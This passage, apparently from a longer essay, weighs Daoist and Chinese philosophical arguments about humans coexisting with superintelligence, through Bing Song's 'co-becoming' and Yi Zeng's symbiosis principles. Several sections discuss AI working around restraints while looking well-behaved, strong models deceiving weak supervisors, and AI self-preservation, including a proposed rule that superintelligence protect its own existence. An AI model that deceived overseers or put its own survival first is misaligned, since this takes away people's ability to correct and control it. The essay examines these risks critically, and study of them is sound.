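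Legge, in *The Texts of Taoism*, translated the two friends' names as Heedless and Hasty and thought the parable represents the antagonism between Daoism and knowledge. The parable could apply to engineers who insist on giving a machine a human face and voice, but it is more disturbing with humanity in Hundun's place. Hundun's kindness to his guests doesn't protect him, because Shu and Hu start drilling to repay it. They want the best for him, but they take their own bodies as the standard of what a complete being needs. A superintelligence that wished people nothing but good could make the same mistake with them.

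Chapter 9 of the *Zhuangzi*, which the Chinese Text Project's *Horses's Hoofs* page gives in full, also describes deaths caused by attempts at improvement. Left alone, horses eat grass, drink water and kick up their legs. Then Bo Le announces that he is good at managing them. He brands them, pares their hooves and ties them up in stables, and two or three in ten die. He then starves them, races them and drills them in formation, with the bit in front and the whip behind, until more than half are dead. People still praise him, as they praise the potter for forcing clay into circles. The author tells the story mainly to criticize rulers, whom he accuses of the same error.

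The surviving horses change too. Free horses only know how to rub necks when they are pleased and kick when they are angry. In harness, they learn to look sideways, twist their necks, work the bit loose and steal the reins. The author blames Bo Le for making thieves of them. AI alignment researchers similarly worry that a model under pressure to behave well may learn to look well behaved while it works around its restraints. On this view, training cannot simply turn an AI into a good companion, because it may also teach the cunning that trainers most want to avoid. The author would see the ethical limits built into Lu Jun's self-correcting systems as a better restraint of the same kind.

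Defenders of alignment can reasonably reply that a horse has a life of its own before Bo Le arrives, while an AI model is a mass of random numbers before training. Training gives the model all its abilities, including the dangerous ones, so there is no capable, untrained model for engineers to leave alone. The potter's clay weakens this reply a little, since the author thinks clay has a nature too, even though it has no life to lose. But the objection then applies to making the pot at all. If anything, chapter 9 is an argument against building AI, and it doesn't support building an AI and then leaving it untrained.

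The same chapter describes a peaceful age of perfect virtue, when people could lead birds and beasts about and climb up to peep into a magpie's nest. They lived side by side with the animals and formed one family with the ten thousand things. Modern authors, including Gong Jun, a contributor to Song and Zhan, quote this passage in favour of coexistence.

This passage describes different kinds of beings living well together, but under demanding conditions. There were no paths on the hills and no boats on the lakes. People wove their clothes and ploughed, so the author does not object to every craft, but they were all equally without knowledge and free from desires, and nobody was much cleverer than anyone else. The peace ended when sages appeared, who knew more than other people and set about improving them with benevolence and ritual. Anyone who quotes the magpie's nest in support of life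 with superintelligence has to explain why the arrival of a far superior intelligence would not end the peace again.

### Heaven and earth as a superior power

In chapter 5 of the *Laozi*, heaven and earth are not benevolent and treat the ten thousand things as straw dogs. The sage is not benevolent either and treats the people the same way. Legge, who titled the chapter *The Use of Emptiness*, explained in a note that worshippers used straw dogs when praying for rain and threw them away afterwards. He did not think the illustration was apt.

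*The Hermeneutics of Contentious Imagery* (2019) reviews commentators' differing views on how harsh the straw dog image is. Wang Bi seems to treat "straw" and "dogs" as separate things. He says that heaven and earth do not grow grass for cattle, but cattle eat it, and do not produce dogs for people, but people eat them. Su Zhe, writing in the Song dynasty, took straw dogs to be ritual figures and denied that any feeling was involved. In his reading, worshippers do not decorate a straw dog out of love or trample it out of dislike.

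The article agrees with Su Zhe. It also examines chapter 14 of the *Zhuangzi*, where people wrap the straw dogs in embroidery before the ceremony and passers-by step on them afterwards. Anyone who then takes the dogs home will have nightmares. The chapter compares Confucius to someone this foolish because he clings to rituals whose time has passed, and the lesson is to treat things as the occasion requires.

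Impartiality is probably the right reading, but it offers people very little protection. Those who fear superintelligence mostly fear that it would be indifferent to humans, as a power that treats humans exactly as it treats grass would be. The point about occasions makes this worse, because a straw dog's occasion ends.

Wang Bi's commentary is more hopeful. The blog page *Tao Te Ching – Chapter 5* quotes a translation in which heaven and earth abide by naturalness and, without their doing anything, the ten thousand things govern one another. People could live quite safely under a superintelligence like this. But unlike heaven and earth, an AI system may well have projects of its own that need people's land or electricity.

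### The true person and the immortals

The *Zhuangzi* also describes people who have risen above ordinary human limits. The true person (*zhenren*) of chapter 6 sleeps without dreaming and neither loves life nor hates death. The AI researcher Yi Zeng has connected this figure with advanced AI. In a line that Capra cites, a true person is someone in whom heaven and the human do not defeat each other. Heaven and the human here are two sides of one person, so the line does not directly describe coexistence between two kinds of being.

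What true people would do for anyone else is much less clear. The same chapter mentions a sage who can destroy a state without losing its people's hearts, and whose benefits reach ten thousand generations though he does not act out of love for humanity. Chapter 2 has a similar figure, the perfect man, who would not feel the heat if the great marshes burned. Life and death make no difference to him, let alone benefit and harm. Such a being would have no reason to seize power, but it would also have little reason to help people in danger.

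Chapter 7 of the Zhuangzi compares the perfect man's mind to a mirror, which responds to things without holding on to them. In Legge's version, on the Chinese Text Project page, he therefore deals successfully with all things "and injures none". The Chinese does not specify who escapes injury, and some translators take it to be the perfect man himself. The ambiguity matters to anyone who would live alongside such a being, because the second reading does not say that others are safe.

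Other passages in chapter 7 are more encouraging. Laozi describes wise kings whose influence reaches everything, though nobody can name what they did, and people find joy in themselves. In another passage, a traveller asks a nameless man how to govern the world, and the man tells him to go away. When the traveller asks again, the man tells him to follow the naturalness of things and leave no room for selfishness. So superior beings sometimes help and sometimes teach, but the wise kings already care about good order, and the nameless man answers only when asked a second time.

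The immortals are more inclined to leave the world. In chapter 12, a border guard tells the legendary king Yao that a sage prospers along with everyone else when the world is in good order and cultivates his own virtue in retirement when it is not. After a thousand years he tires of the world and rides a white cloud to the home of the high god. Later religious Daoists, however, credited immortals with teaching, and attributed one commentary on the *Laozi* to Ancestral Master Lü, one of the best-known immortals.

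But immortals usually begin as human beings. The Big Think excerpt reports the philosopher Gai Fei's point that some Daoist adepts swallowed crystals and metals to give themselves a lasting, metallic body, which makes them look like early cyborgs. (The excerpt calls this inner alchemy, but taking elixirs belongs to outer alchemy.) Their example is a decent precedent for people who want to merge with machines, but it gives little support for trusting a machine that has never been human.

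### What the stories favour

The most accepting passage, in chapter 6 of the *Zhuangzi*, is about illness. Master Yu, badly deformed by disease, speculates cheerfully that nature may turn his buttocks into wheels and his spirit into a horse, so that he will never need a carriage again. Capra reads this as openness to a fusion of the human and the technological. But Master Yu did not choose his disease and cannot cure it. His calm makes sense as a response to something nobody can prevent, as does calm in the face of heaven and earth in *Laozi* 5, whereas people still decide whether to build a superintelligence.

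Where people do have a choice, the stories of Cook Ding and the automaton support accepting tools, but the tools in them remain under someone's control. The gardener's story supports refusing them, though it includes Confucius's objection. The stories of Hundun and Bo Le's horses support leaving things alone, which for a machine that does not yet exist means not making it.

None of the stories describes a superior being that humans built. The automaton comes closest, but it is no stronger than its maker. The true person and the immortals are superior to ordinary people, but nobody built them, and they don't compete with ordinary people for anything. An author who cites them as evidence that superintelligence would be safe to live with must first show that it would want as little as they do.

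## Bing Song: calm about superhuman AI and the idea of co-becoming

Song's remark about the immortals is part of a longer project. She edited *Intelligence and Wisdom* (2021), a collection of essays on AI, mostly by philosophers of Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, and her essay in the magazine *Noema* presents the book's general argument to a wider public. In the book, Robin Wang asks whether a machine can flow like Dao, and Yi Zeng writes about a harmonious society of humans and AI.

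Song reports that many of these philosophers still worry about data manipulation and the loss of human autonomy and purpose in life. Confucians seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten duties that hold families together. When Song says that there has been "much less panic" in China than in the West, she means panic about existential risk, the danger that AI might wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

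### Three explanations for the calm

Song first argues that people who never considered humans supreme should find it easier to accept something more intelligent. Chinese thinkers took the idea of a trinity of heaven, earth and humanity from the *Yijing* (*Book of Changes*), an ancient classic that influenced both Confucians and Daoists. In this view, humans can learn from nature and help it flourish, but they are part of it and do well only by following its laws. Buddhism gives humans even less precedence, because it teaches that all sentient beings are equal.

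This helps with the fear that AI would end humanity's time as the cleverest species, since someone brought up on the *Yijing* might well not mind the loss of status. It doesn't help with the fear that AI might kill everyone. A mouse doesn't have to think itself supreme to have good reason to fear a cat. Giving up humanity's special rank may even make the fear of being killed worse, since it removes one reason for a superior being to treat people better than it treats anything else.

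The *Yijing* also teaches that everything constantly changes, and Song thinks this makes Chinese people more comfortable with uncertainty. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the book: "There is no situation without a way out." This is sensible advice about most setbacks, because people can usually recover later, but a species cannot recover from extinction. Song adds that Confucians expect people to anticipate and manage change. Anyone who took this seriously would want to control how AI develops, so it is unclear why this expectation would make people calm.

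Her last explanation is that all three traditions teach people to look for the source of trouble in themselves. On this view, social good begins with self-cultivation, and people will not create morally sound AI unless they first become ethically reflective. But this shifts the alarm from AI to people without reducing it, because anyone who believes that safe AI depends on humanity giving up greed and zero-sum competition should be very worried.

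The idea has some merit, since companies that cared less about winning could spend longer on safety. But developers of good character could still mistakenly train a model that pursues the wrong goal, just as conscientious engineers have built bridges that fell down.

### An immortal that people may have to suppress

The essay claims that AI may be one more super-being beside the immortals, but also that it is unnatural and sometimes needs suppressing. These claims are hard to reconcile. Nobody in the Daoist stories suppresses an immortal, and people probably could not suppress an AI that was like one.

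Song is partly reporting the views of different philosophers, so she does not have to make them all agree. The two claims could also apply at different times. People could restrain AI while they are still stronger than it, and accept its company once they are not. This is consistent, but it makes the thought about immortals a consolation for when restraint has failed, not a reason to let it fail.

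Many philosophers in Song's account doubted that machines would surpass people, so they didn't need the *Yijing* to stay calm about superhuman AI.

This doubt was common around 2020, including among scientists. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report a 2021 Chinese survey that included 63 people with honours from leading AI and computing bodies. When asked what kind of animal autonomous AI could match, at most, before 2030, about a fifth of this group chose the fruit fly and fewer than 5 percent chose humans.

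Doubt about machine intelligence is very hard to defend after AI's recent results in mathematics. In her slides for a Tokyo lecture, *Ideas for a Changing World* (2025), Song lists supposed limits of machine intelligence, including domain-specific capabilities, trouble transferring what a system has learned, linear thinking, and a lack of emotions and inner feelings.

The first two items describe the AI of 2020 much better than the AI of 2026, since the same model can now prove a theorem and write software. AI may indeed lack inner feelings, which might make it a worse companion, but that would not stop it from outthinking people.

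### Whether people in China are less alarmed

Song gives no figures for her claim that China is calmer. The best-known comparison is a 2022 Ipsos poll, in which 78 percent of Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, the highest share of any country polled. The American figure was 35 percent.

Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found similar optimism when they questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. They took many of their questions from American polls, which makes a rough comparison possible:

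| Question | Students in Beijing, 2024 | US adults, 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings more good than harm | 80% agree | 35% agree |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% agree | 67% think it at least moderately likely |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree | 44% think extinction from AI very or somewhat likely |
| A six-month pause on developing large AI systems | 35% support it | 51–61% support it, depending on the poll |
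| Everyday worry about AI | 49% have little or none | 72% have little or none |

The students were much more hopeful than the Americans and saw less danger to humanity, which supports Song. But they were also more likely to have some everyday worries. When Corvino and Li asked about likely causes of human extinction, the students ranked AI last, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics, as Americans had in a nearly identical poll. Eighty-five percent of the students said that the government should regulate AI.

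These are elite students, and the wording differs between the polls. Corvino and Li add that people living under an authoritarian government may give answers that sound acceptable. The students submitted their WeChat accounts to receive payment, which probably made such answers more likely.

Zeng and Sun's survey is closer to Song's subject because it asked about "strong AI", which they defined as both human-level AI and superintelligence. They collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, partly by sharing the questionnaire on social media. Nearly 30 percent of the respondents worked in AI and another 27 percent in other natural sciences, so the sample was not representative of the Chinese public.

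More than three quarters thought strong AI was achievable, and 77 percent thought people should develop it. About 69 percent thought it could live harmoniously with humans. But 68 percent also thought it would pose an existential risk, and the risk respondents named most often was that people could not control it.

If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 percent of the sample must have believed both that strong AI endangers humanity's existence and that people should build it anyway. Their calm did not come from believing it was safe, and most of them did not share the philosophers' doubt that such a machine was possible.

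The gap between 68 percent in 2021 and 17 percent in 2024 is large, but the polls used different samples and questions. Corvino and Li asked about "machines with AI", while Zeng and Sun asked about something at least as intelligent as a person. People may feel relaxed about the AI they know and still fear a superhuman one. The polls therefore support Song's claim about AI in general, but not about superintelligence, since no Western poll in this comparison used the same question about it. The polls are also too old to show how people feel after the advances of 2025 and 2026.

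Some prominent Chinese scientists are alarmed about AI. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American institute that warns about superintelligence, quotes the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. Yi Zeng, who contributed to Song's volume, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

Even where people in China are more optimistic, ancient philosophy may not be the reason. Corvino and Li point out that people across the Global South also tend to be hopeful about AI, and most of those countries have no Daoist tradition. Like China, many of them have had recent economic growth or hope for it, and people whose lives have improved along with new technology may well expect further improvement. Zeng and Sun's respondents most often mentioned higher productivity and a more convenient life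 as advantages.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a similar order of priorities in policy. Chinese scientists had been raising concerns about AI safety since the late 2010s, but safety came second to faster growth as a possible policy priority.

Song concedes that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. If so, most people there do not live by the belief that supposedly keeps them calm. In the book excerpted in Big Think, the editors add that early followers of the schools Song cites often rebuked machines, and that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese thought can serve business and geopolitical interests. The traditions may still have some influence. A better test would compare China with richer countries that share much of its Confucian and Buddhist heritage, such as Japan and South Korea.

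### From oneness to co-becoming

In Song and Zhan's collection, which grew out of three workshops in 2021 and 2022, Song moves from explaining calm about superhuman AI to recommending a philosophy. The book's central idea is *gongsheng*, or co-becoming, the view that things live and develop together and that none is self-contained. Song derives it from three old Chinese ideas and supports it with the Buddhist view that everything arises in dependence on other things.

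Song draws on the unity of heaven and humanity to claim that people come from heaven or Dao and never become separate from it. The oneness of all beings means that everything has the same substance, which Zhang Zai held to be *qi*. The Ming dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming (1472–1529) went further and wrote that plants, tiles and stones share the innate knowing of human beings. The third idea, *shengsheng*, is the constant giving and renewing of life, which some translate as "live and let live". Song tells of the philosopher Zhou Dunyi, who refused to weed the grass outside his window because it was trying to grow just as he was.

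Modern biology seems to confirm this view. Human health depends on gut bacteria, and some biologists argue that natural selection acts on a host and its microbes together. Song concludes that politics and ethics should start from relationships, and that people should practise modesty, self-restraint and compassion.

She also concludes that "there is no such thing as zero-sum game", because all beings come from the same source. This does not follow. Brothers have often fought over a throne that both could claim because of their common origin. Her own contributors are less optimistic. Wu Genyou, who writes about Confucianism, notes that Zhang Zai's world of *qi* includes "attacking and seizing" among people and animals.

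Song replies that harmony was never meant to exclude conflict. She compares it to making a thick soup, in which different ingredients adjust to one another and change together through give-and-take and sacrifice. She is open about the losses, but her comparison should worry anyone who wants humanity to survive alongside superintelligence, because the ingredients of a soup lose their shape and a cook may leave some of them out. Zhou Dunyi could also spare his grass safely because it was no threat to his home.

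A weaker party would want some protection that does not depend on the stronger one's goodwill. Song acknowledges that the tradition has a "general shortage of intellectual resources" for individual rights against the authorities. It is therefore unlikely to offer people stronger rights against a superhuman machine. To address the shortage, Song suggests learning from convivialism, a French movement that defends individuality within a life of mutual dependence.

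### Co-becoming in the Daoist books

In his chapter in Song and Zhan, Gong Jun looks for co-becoming in the *Laozi* and the *Zhuangzi*. His main passage from the *Laozi* is chapter 16, where the ten thousand things arise together. A Tang dynasty commentator took this to mean that they are born together. Gong contrasts this with "self-creation" in chapter 7, where heaven and earth last because they do not live for themselves. Wang Bi explained that things that live for themselves come into conflict.

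This is a better starting point for thinking about AI than common origin because it gives a condition under which beings can live together, namely that they don't put their own existence first. Some AI researchers worry that AI might not meet this condition. In her Tokyo lecture, Song includes a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI could develop self-preservation instincts and manipulate people. Wang Bi would expect trouble from such a machine because it would be living for itself.

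According to Gong Jun, co-becoming for Zhuangzi means respecting the nature of each thing and letting it transform itself, so self-creation is no longer the opposite of living together. If an AI had aims of its own, they would be a source of conflict by the reasoning of the *Laozi*, but following the *Zhuangzi* might mean not interfering with them. Gong Jun notices this difference between the books but doesn't have to settle it, because he is writing about humans and nature.

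He also quotes the commentator Cheng Xuanying, who explains that the animals in Zhuangzi's age of perfect virtue could travel with people without fear because people had no intention of harming them. If a superintelligence took the place of those people and humans took the place of the animals, humans would be safe beside it on the same condition. Cheng Xuanying assumes the condition is met, but whether an AI system intends harm is one of the main things alignment researchers are trying to find out.

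Gong Jun insists that nobody reaches co-becoming through intellect. Laozi and Zhuangzi both recommend turning away from the senses and outward knowledge, because analysis separates a person from Dao. Superintelligence is defined by extreme cognitive ability. If Gong Jun is right, that ability would not lead it to live well with others, and might make doing so harder.

Xia Chen uses the *Taiping jing*, or *Scripture on Great Peace*, to support environmental ethics. The scripture measures wealth by the abundance of living things, so the loss of a species impoverishes heaven and earth. Great peace means that nothing suffers harm, not even a single plant or animal. The scripture also teaches *chengfu*, the inheritance of wrongdoing. Each person suffers for the misdeeds of the previous five generations and passes on consequences to the next five.

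This scripture perhaps deals with unequal power more than any other text in the collection. One passage states that the Dao of heaven is to help the weak. Another compares living things to livestock, whose lives depend on how their owners treat them, and calls humans the "Master of Fate" for domestic animals. This is in tension with Song's claim that Daoism gives humans no supreme place. Xia Chen takes it as a reason for humans to protect other species, but it also suggests what might happen to people if they lost that position, since most livestock do not live to old age.

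The duty to help the weak would suit a superintelligence well, if it accepted the duty. In the scripture, heaven enforces this duty by hearing the resentment of the poor and responding with disasters. Xia Chen replaces this heaven with ecological damage, which does harm people who ruin the land they live on. A machine that did not need clean water or fertile soil would escape that harm.

### AI among the ten thousand things

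The collection barely discusses AI. Its index has no entry for AI, and Song's opening list of global crises, which runs from political division to pandemics and nuclear war, leaves it out. Gong Jun and Xia Chen make no argument about it, and Zhan mentions robots only once, in a remark about the meaning of "consciousness". Gardels's summary of the book, *The Philosophy Of Co-Becoming*, presents it as an answer to ecological crisis and excessive individualism and does not mention AI either. Anyone who cites the book as a philosophy of human–AI symbiosis therefore has to extend its ideas to AI.

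In the Tokyo lecture, Song counts AI systems among the ten thousand things, because the classical word for a thing, *wu*, covers people, animals, stones and man-made objects. She calls AI systems "active" things because they learn, remember and make decisions, and says that they and humans co-evolve. She argues that since Zhang Zai called all things his companions, people should treat AI as a companion too. She credits the first version of this argument to Yao Zhongqiu, a contributor to *Intelligence and Wisdom*.

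This explains where AI belongs in the old scheme more clearly than her *Noema* essay did. Artefacts were always part of the ten thousand things, so AI is neither an immortal nor an intruder in nature. But the class is so broad that placing AI in it gives little guidance on how to treat it. Landmines belong to it too, and Zhang Zai's followers would still remove them despite owing them respect. Song still needs another standard for deciding which companions to welcome and which to restrain, and naturalness can no longer provide it if artefacts belong on the same footing as everything else.

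Song's advice is almost entirely for humans. In the lecture, she makes collective self-examination the "first order priority", along with a new kind of education for wisdom. The Berggruen Institute's page *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Human Relations* describes her chapter in a later book as presenting AI companions as catalysts for human self-inquiry and spiritual growth. One slide in the lecture shows hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot, with the question "Will humans love us back?" With a superintelligence, people would need to know whether it would love them back, which human self-cultivation can't guarantee.

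Song's chapter in the collection contains the beginning of an answer. She says humans should be guardians of the planet because they have the most advanced consciousness known and a disproportionate power to destroy. If power creates the duty, a more powerful machine would have it too. Song does not draw this conclusion, and she would still have to explain why the machine would care about its duty. She doesn't expect even humans to behave well by nature, and says they cannot simply let it take its course.

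Much of her practical advice does not depend on the tradition. People can favour cooperation over arms races, or hold back a dangerous technology, without drawing on Zhang Zai. The tradition contributes more to the idea of companionship, because most Western ethics gives people no reason to feel kinship with an object that cannot suffer. Such a reason would matter if AI systems turned out to deserve consideration, but it does not show that they would be safe.

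### Re-engineering an old concept

In his chapter in Song and Zhan, Zhan openly describes the project as "conceptual engineering", the attempt to improve a concept instead of recording how people use it. Philosophers have tried this with "woman" and "marriage", and "planet" is another example. Zhan acknowledges that the recent popularity of *gongsheng* traces back to the translation of the biological word "symbiosis", and that many current uses revise its meaning. It would therefore be unfair to accuse him of passing off a modern idea as an ancient one.

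Conceptual engineers who change a word's meaning have to show that they are still talking about the same subject. Someone who redefines "marriage" as a business partnership has not discovered anything about marriage. Zhan considers several ways to show this, including the theory that causes in the world fix what a word refers to, and finds them unpromising for a word as abstract as *gongsheng*. He prefers to judge a new meaning by its goal, so that different uses of the word belong together if they help build a better theory of reality, one in which things exist by becoming together.

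This goal already contains the idea that needs support. A definition's usefulness to a theory of co-becoming cannot persuade anyone who doubts that things become together, let alone that they do so to everyone's benefit. Zhan admits that the goal remains underspecified and that how to tell which interpretation serves it best is an open question. He thinks Chinese philosophy tolerates this vagueness better than English-language philosophy does, partly because the two characters of *gongsheng* each have many associations.

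Those associations are a problem when the subject is AI. If an author shows that humans and AI will be *gongsheng* in the biological sense, readers will take the relationship to be a good one, because the social sense implies approval. The contributors agreed not to equate the two senses, but this helps only if writers on AI do the same.

Openly reworking an old concept therefore answers only part of the charge of loose borrowing. A writer who does this is honest about where the concept comes from, but can no longer use its age as evidence. Song's inference from "all beings have one source" to "no game is zero-sum" would be just as weak if both claims were new. Zhan himself leaves room for sceptics, since he says that a discussion like this can become a successful theory only when its goal is much clearer.

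## Yi Zeng: a society shared with superintelligence

Yi Zeng, who contributed to Song's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, has planned for life with superintelligence in much more detail than Song. He is a computer scientist at Renmin University, previously at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. While Song mostly advises humans, Zeng also sets out duties for machines and tries to work out how engineers could get machines to fulfil them.

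Zeng draws most of his arguments from evolution and neuroscience. His talk of harmony, symbiosis and the cosmos sounds like the unity of heaven and humanity, but he mentions neither that doctrine nor Daoism in his main texts.

### From human-centred to cosmos-centred AI

Zeng was the lead drafter of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019), which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for planning to keep AI beneficial to "society and nature". In November 2020 he presented a broader vision to the German Ethics Council, which advises Germany's government and parliament. A slide in his presentation, *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, places well-known visions of AI on a scale from "human centric" to "ecology/cosmos centric". They include Stanford's human-centred AI, the European Union's trustworthy AI, and "harmonious AI", which Zeng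 also calls "AI for optimizing symbiosis".

Zeng traces symbiosis to Confucian harmony of around 500 BCE, although the word "cosmos" suggests heaven. He extends this harmony from the self, the family and the government to races and countries, and finally to humans and AI. He places it alongside the Japanese ideal of *wa*, or harmony within a group, and Ubuntu, an African philosophy often summed up as "I am because we are".

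All three ideals are about life in a human community. In Zeng's description of *wa*, members put sustaining a harmonious community before their personal interests. This would be an excellent rule for a superintelligence to follow, but if humans were the weaker members, following it could require them to accept heavy losses for the sake of harmony.

The same slides contain a more practical complaint that matters more for Zeng's later work. Food delivery companies in China used algorithms that kept shortening delivery times, on the reasoning that if some riders could go faster, the others could too. Slow riders lost money. Zeng pointed out that these systems did not understand what speeding meant for a rider, or what it meant to kill someone. He concluded that existing machines process information without understanding it, and much of his programme is an attempt to build one that understands.

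### Nine forms of life

Zeng, Lu and Sun (2023), in *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, describe a future society with at least nine forms of life. Five make up its "human-based" core:

- humans as they are now;
- humans with brain–computer interfaces or similar enhancements;
- digital humans, meaning copies of human minds;
- artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches humans in all cognitive functions;
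- superintelligence, which surpasses them in all of these.

The other four are animals, plants, and artificial versions of both. Today's AI belongs to none of the nine, because Zeng, Lu and Sun class it as lifeless "machine intelligence" that serves the living members.

They stipulate that AGI and superintelligence would be alive. In the old scheme, all nine would count among the ten thousand things, but so would a present-day chatbot. The classics therefore give no basis for distinguishing living AI from lifeless AI, which matters because only living AI has rights in this society.

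The *Principles* contain eleven rules for AGI and superintelligence, six for humans and five for both. The main ones are:

| Who must follow them | Rules |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence | Match or exceed humans in empathy and altruism; do not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm; obey the law; protect their own existence without endangering anyone else's |
| Humans | Do nothing to other forms of life that they would not want done to themselves; respect AI's privacy unless it threatens human safety; check the beings they create; adapt their laws |
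| Both | Respect each other's autonomy; settle conflicts through empathy and altruism; write the society's rules together; protect the environment |

Instructing both sides is an improvement on telling only humans to cultivate themselves. (The human rule about not doing to others what you would not want is also very close to a saying of Confucius, though the *Principles* do not name him or any other thinker.)

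The rule on self-protection is harder to reconcile with Wang Bi's warning about things that live for themselves, because a superintelligence following it would preserve itself, within limits. Zeng, Lu and Sun also forbid humans to seek humanity's overall benefit by challenging the survival of AGI and superintelligence as groups, unless those groups pose an "extreme existential risk". People who only suspected such a risk would have to wait, and by the time they were sure, they might be unable to act. The privacy rule has a similar problem, because people may have to look inside an AI to find out whether it threatens them.

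Zeng, Lu and Sun are fairly hopeful about how such a society would turn out. They define superintelligence as surpassing humans in every cognitive function, so they think it will probably surpass them in empathy and altruism too. I think this definition is less reassuring than they suggest. If engineers built a system that was far better than people at science, strategy and persuasion but cared about nobody, it would be no less dangerous for failing to meet the definition.

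### Nature-inspired design and *ziran*

One of the rules for AGI and superintelligence is called "Nature-inspired Humanization". Zeng, Lu and Sun reason that the universe and the Earth took billions of years to shape natural intelligence, and that AGI and superintelligence are extensions of natural evolution. They conclude that engineers should draw on natural intelligence. They also want the machines to be human-like, so that they fit into human society more easily.

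"Nature" here means the natural world and the minds that evolved in it. This differs from *ziran*, because an engineer who copies a brain is still imposing a design, or in Daoist terms carving the block. The "humanization" half of the rule is even further from Daoism. Engineers who followed it would repeat the mistake of the two emperors who killed Hundun by drilling holes in him so that he could see, hear, eat and breathe as humans do.

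Calling AI an extension of evolution has no obvious implications. If it means only that evolved beings build AI, the same is true of nuclear weapons. If it means that AI will behave as evolved things do, it is not very reassuring, because evolution also produced parasites such as de Bary's tapeworms. The claim works better as a design rule that AI should copy how human minds work, since they are the best-known example of minds with morality. That rule may be a sensible bet for an engineer, but it doesn't depend on the *Laozi*.

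### The true person on a slide

Zeng does bring in Daoism in his slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, which are undated but cite the *Principles* of 2023. Under the heading of future AI as a "beneficial living becoming", he presents the Confucian exemplary person (*junzi*), the Daoist true person (*zhenren*) and the Buddha as models for AGI and superintelligence. He explains the true person only as "a man of pure soul".

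This treats superintelligence as a possible sage and addresses the instruction to the machine. The idea has some appeal, since none of the three figures is a conqueror. But they would respond differently if a flood threatened a town. The exemplary person would feel a duty to organise the defences, and a Buddha would feel compassion for everyone in danger. The true person of the *Zhuangzi* neither loves life nor hates death, and might not be troubled. He would also see little point in the rule that a superintelligence should protect its own existence.

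People approach all three ideals through long self-cultivation, while Zeng uses robotics to work towards a moral machine. He lists his group's experiments on a robot that recognises itself in a mirror, a robot model of pain, and a model that reproduces the rubber hand illusion, in which people come to feel that a fake hand is their own. He hopes to build on these to reach empathy and altruism, and he describes the altruistic behaviour so far as "very initial". His starting point, a robot's recognition of its own body, contrasts with the *Zhuangzi*, in which people become one with heaven partly by forgetting their bodies.

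### Oversight from outside

In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025), Zeng, Zhao and colleagues turn the programme into a plan for alignment. They start from a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method that uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the kinds they prefer more likely. People cannot give good feedback on work they don't understand, so the method would fail with a superintelligence.

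One alternative is to let a weaker AI supervise a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4 under the supervision of a model at the level of the much weaker GPT-2, and still recovered much of GPT-4's ability. They object that a strong model may learn to deceive a weak supervisor. A superintelligence might also have no motive to keep accepting anyone's supervision.

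They still want external oversight, but they want it to be more automated. AI-assisted tests would try to provoke bad behaviour to reveal where a model's values differ from people's. Interpretable methods, which show people what is happening inside a model, would help find the cause so that the system could correct it. Humans would keep the final decision. The safeguards would have several levels to suit AI at different stages, and would change as human values changed.

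Much of this is useful regardless of one's view of symbiosis. But the automated tests also rely on AI, so someone has to make sure that a stronger model cannot fool them. Zeng and colleagues raise the same problem about weak supervisors.

### A sense of self and empathy

Oversight also has trouble with situations nobody foresaw. Zeng and colleagues therefore want "intrinsic" alignment, in which an AI cares about people without being told to. In their plan, the machine first develops a self: it perceives its own body, accumulates experiences, recognises the effects of its actions and knows what it can do. It then learns to distinguish itself from others and to infer what they think and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. Next, it develops affective empathy, feeling something of what others feel. Moral intuition, moral reasoning and altruistic behaviour are supposed to grow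 out of these abilities.

The evidence for this order comes mainly from the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the care that mammals give their young. Mammals feel anxious when separated from others or excluded, and they enjoy company and approval. Over time, the bond between mother and offspring spread to mates, kin and larger groups, and eventually became human ethics. Zeng and colleagues add that recent studies have built simple agents that put others' interests first when these conflict with their own.

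The only classical Chinese work among the paper's 57 references is by Wang Yangming. He summed up much of his ethics in four sentences, which Zeng also quotes in his slides: the substance of the mind lacks good and evil, both appear when intentions form, conscience knows one from the other, and moral knowing means doing good and removing evil. Zeng and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that a model has neither good nor evil before training and acquires both from human data. Human feedback is then meant to teach it the difference. In their view it cannot really know the difference, because knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and thinking requires a self. They base the last step on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", which doesn't work as "you think, therefore you are".

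An untrained network is not much like Wang Yangming's mind without good and evil. He believed that everyone has innate moral knowing, which selfish desires cover up, so self-cultivation recovers something people already have, whereas an untrained network has no such knowing to recover. The first sentence of his four-sentence teaching is also hard to interpret. *Wang Yang-ming's Four-Sentence Teaching*, an article that finds a wisdom like that of Chan (Zen) Buddhism in it, reports that his two prominent disciples disagreed about whether intentions, innate knowing and things are also beyond good and evil.

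Zeng and colleagues draw on Wang Yangming only for his account of how good and evil arise. They do not use his doctrine of cosmic unity, which extends innate knowing to plants, tiles and stones, though someone could try to argue from it that a machine shares that knowing.

A sense of self also seems unlikely to make a machine safer. In a lecture summarised in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi* (2025), Zeng imagined an AI ordered to complete a complex computation no matter what. It might eliminate humans to have all the computers to itself. This AI would be dangerous without a sense of self, and giving it one might add a selfish motive. Empathy is supposed to prevent that, but the evidence from mammals is mixed. A mother bear's care for her cubs makes her more dangerous to everyone else. Humans did extend their morality beyond kin, but slowly and unevenly, and a superintelligence would start out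 with no kinship to us.

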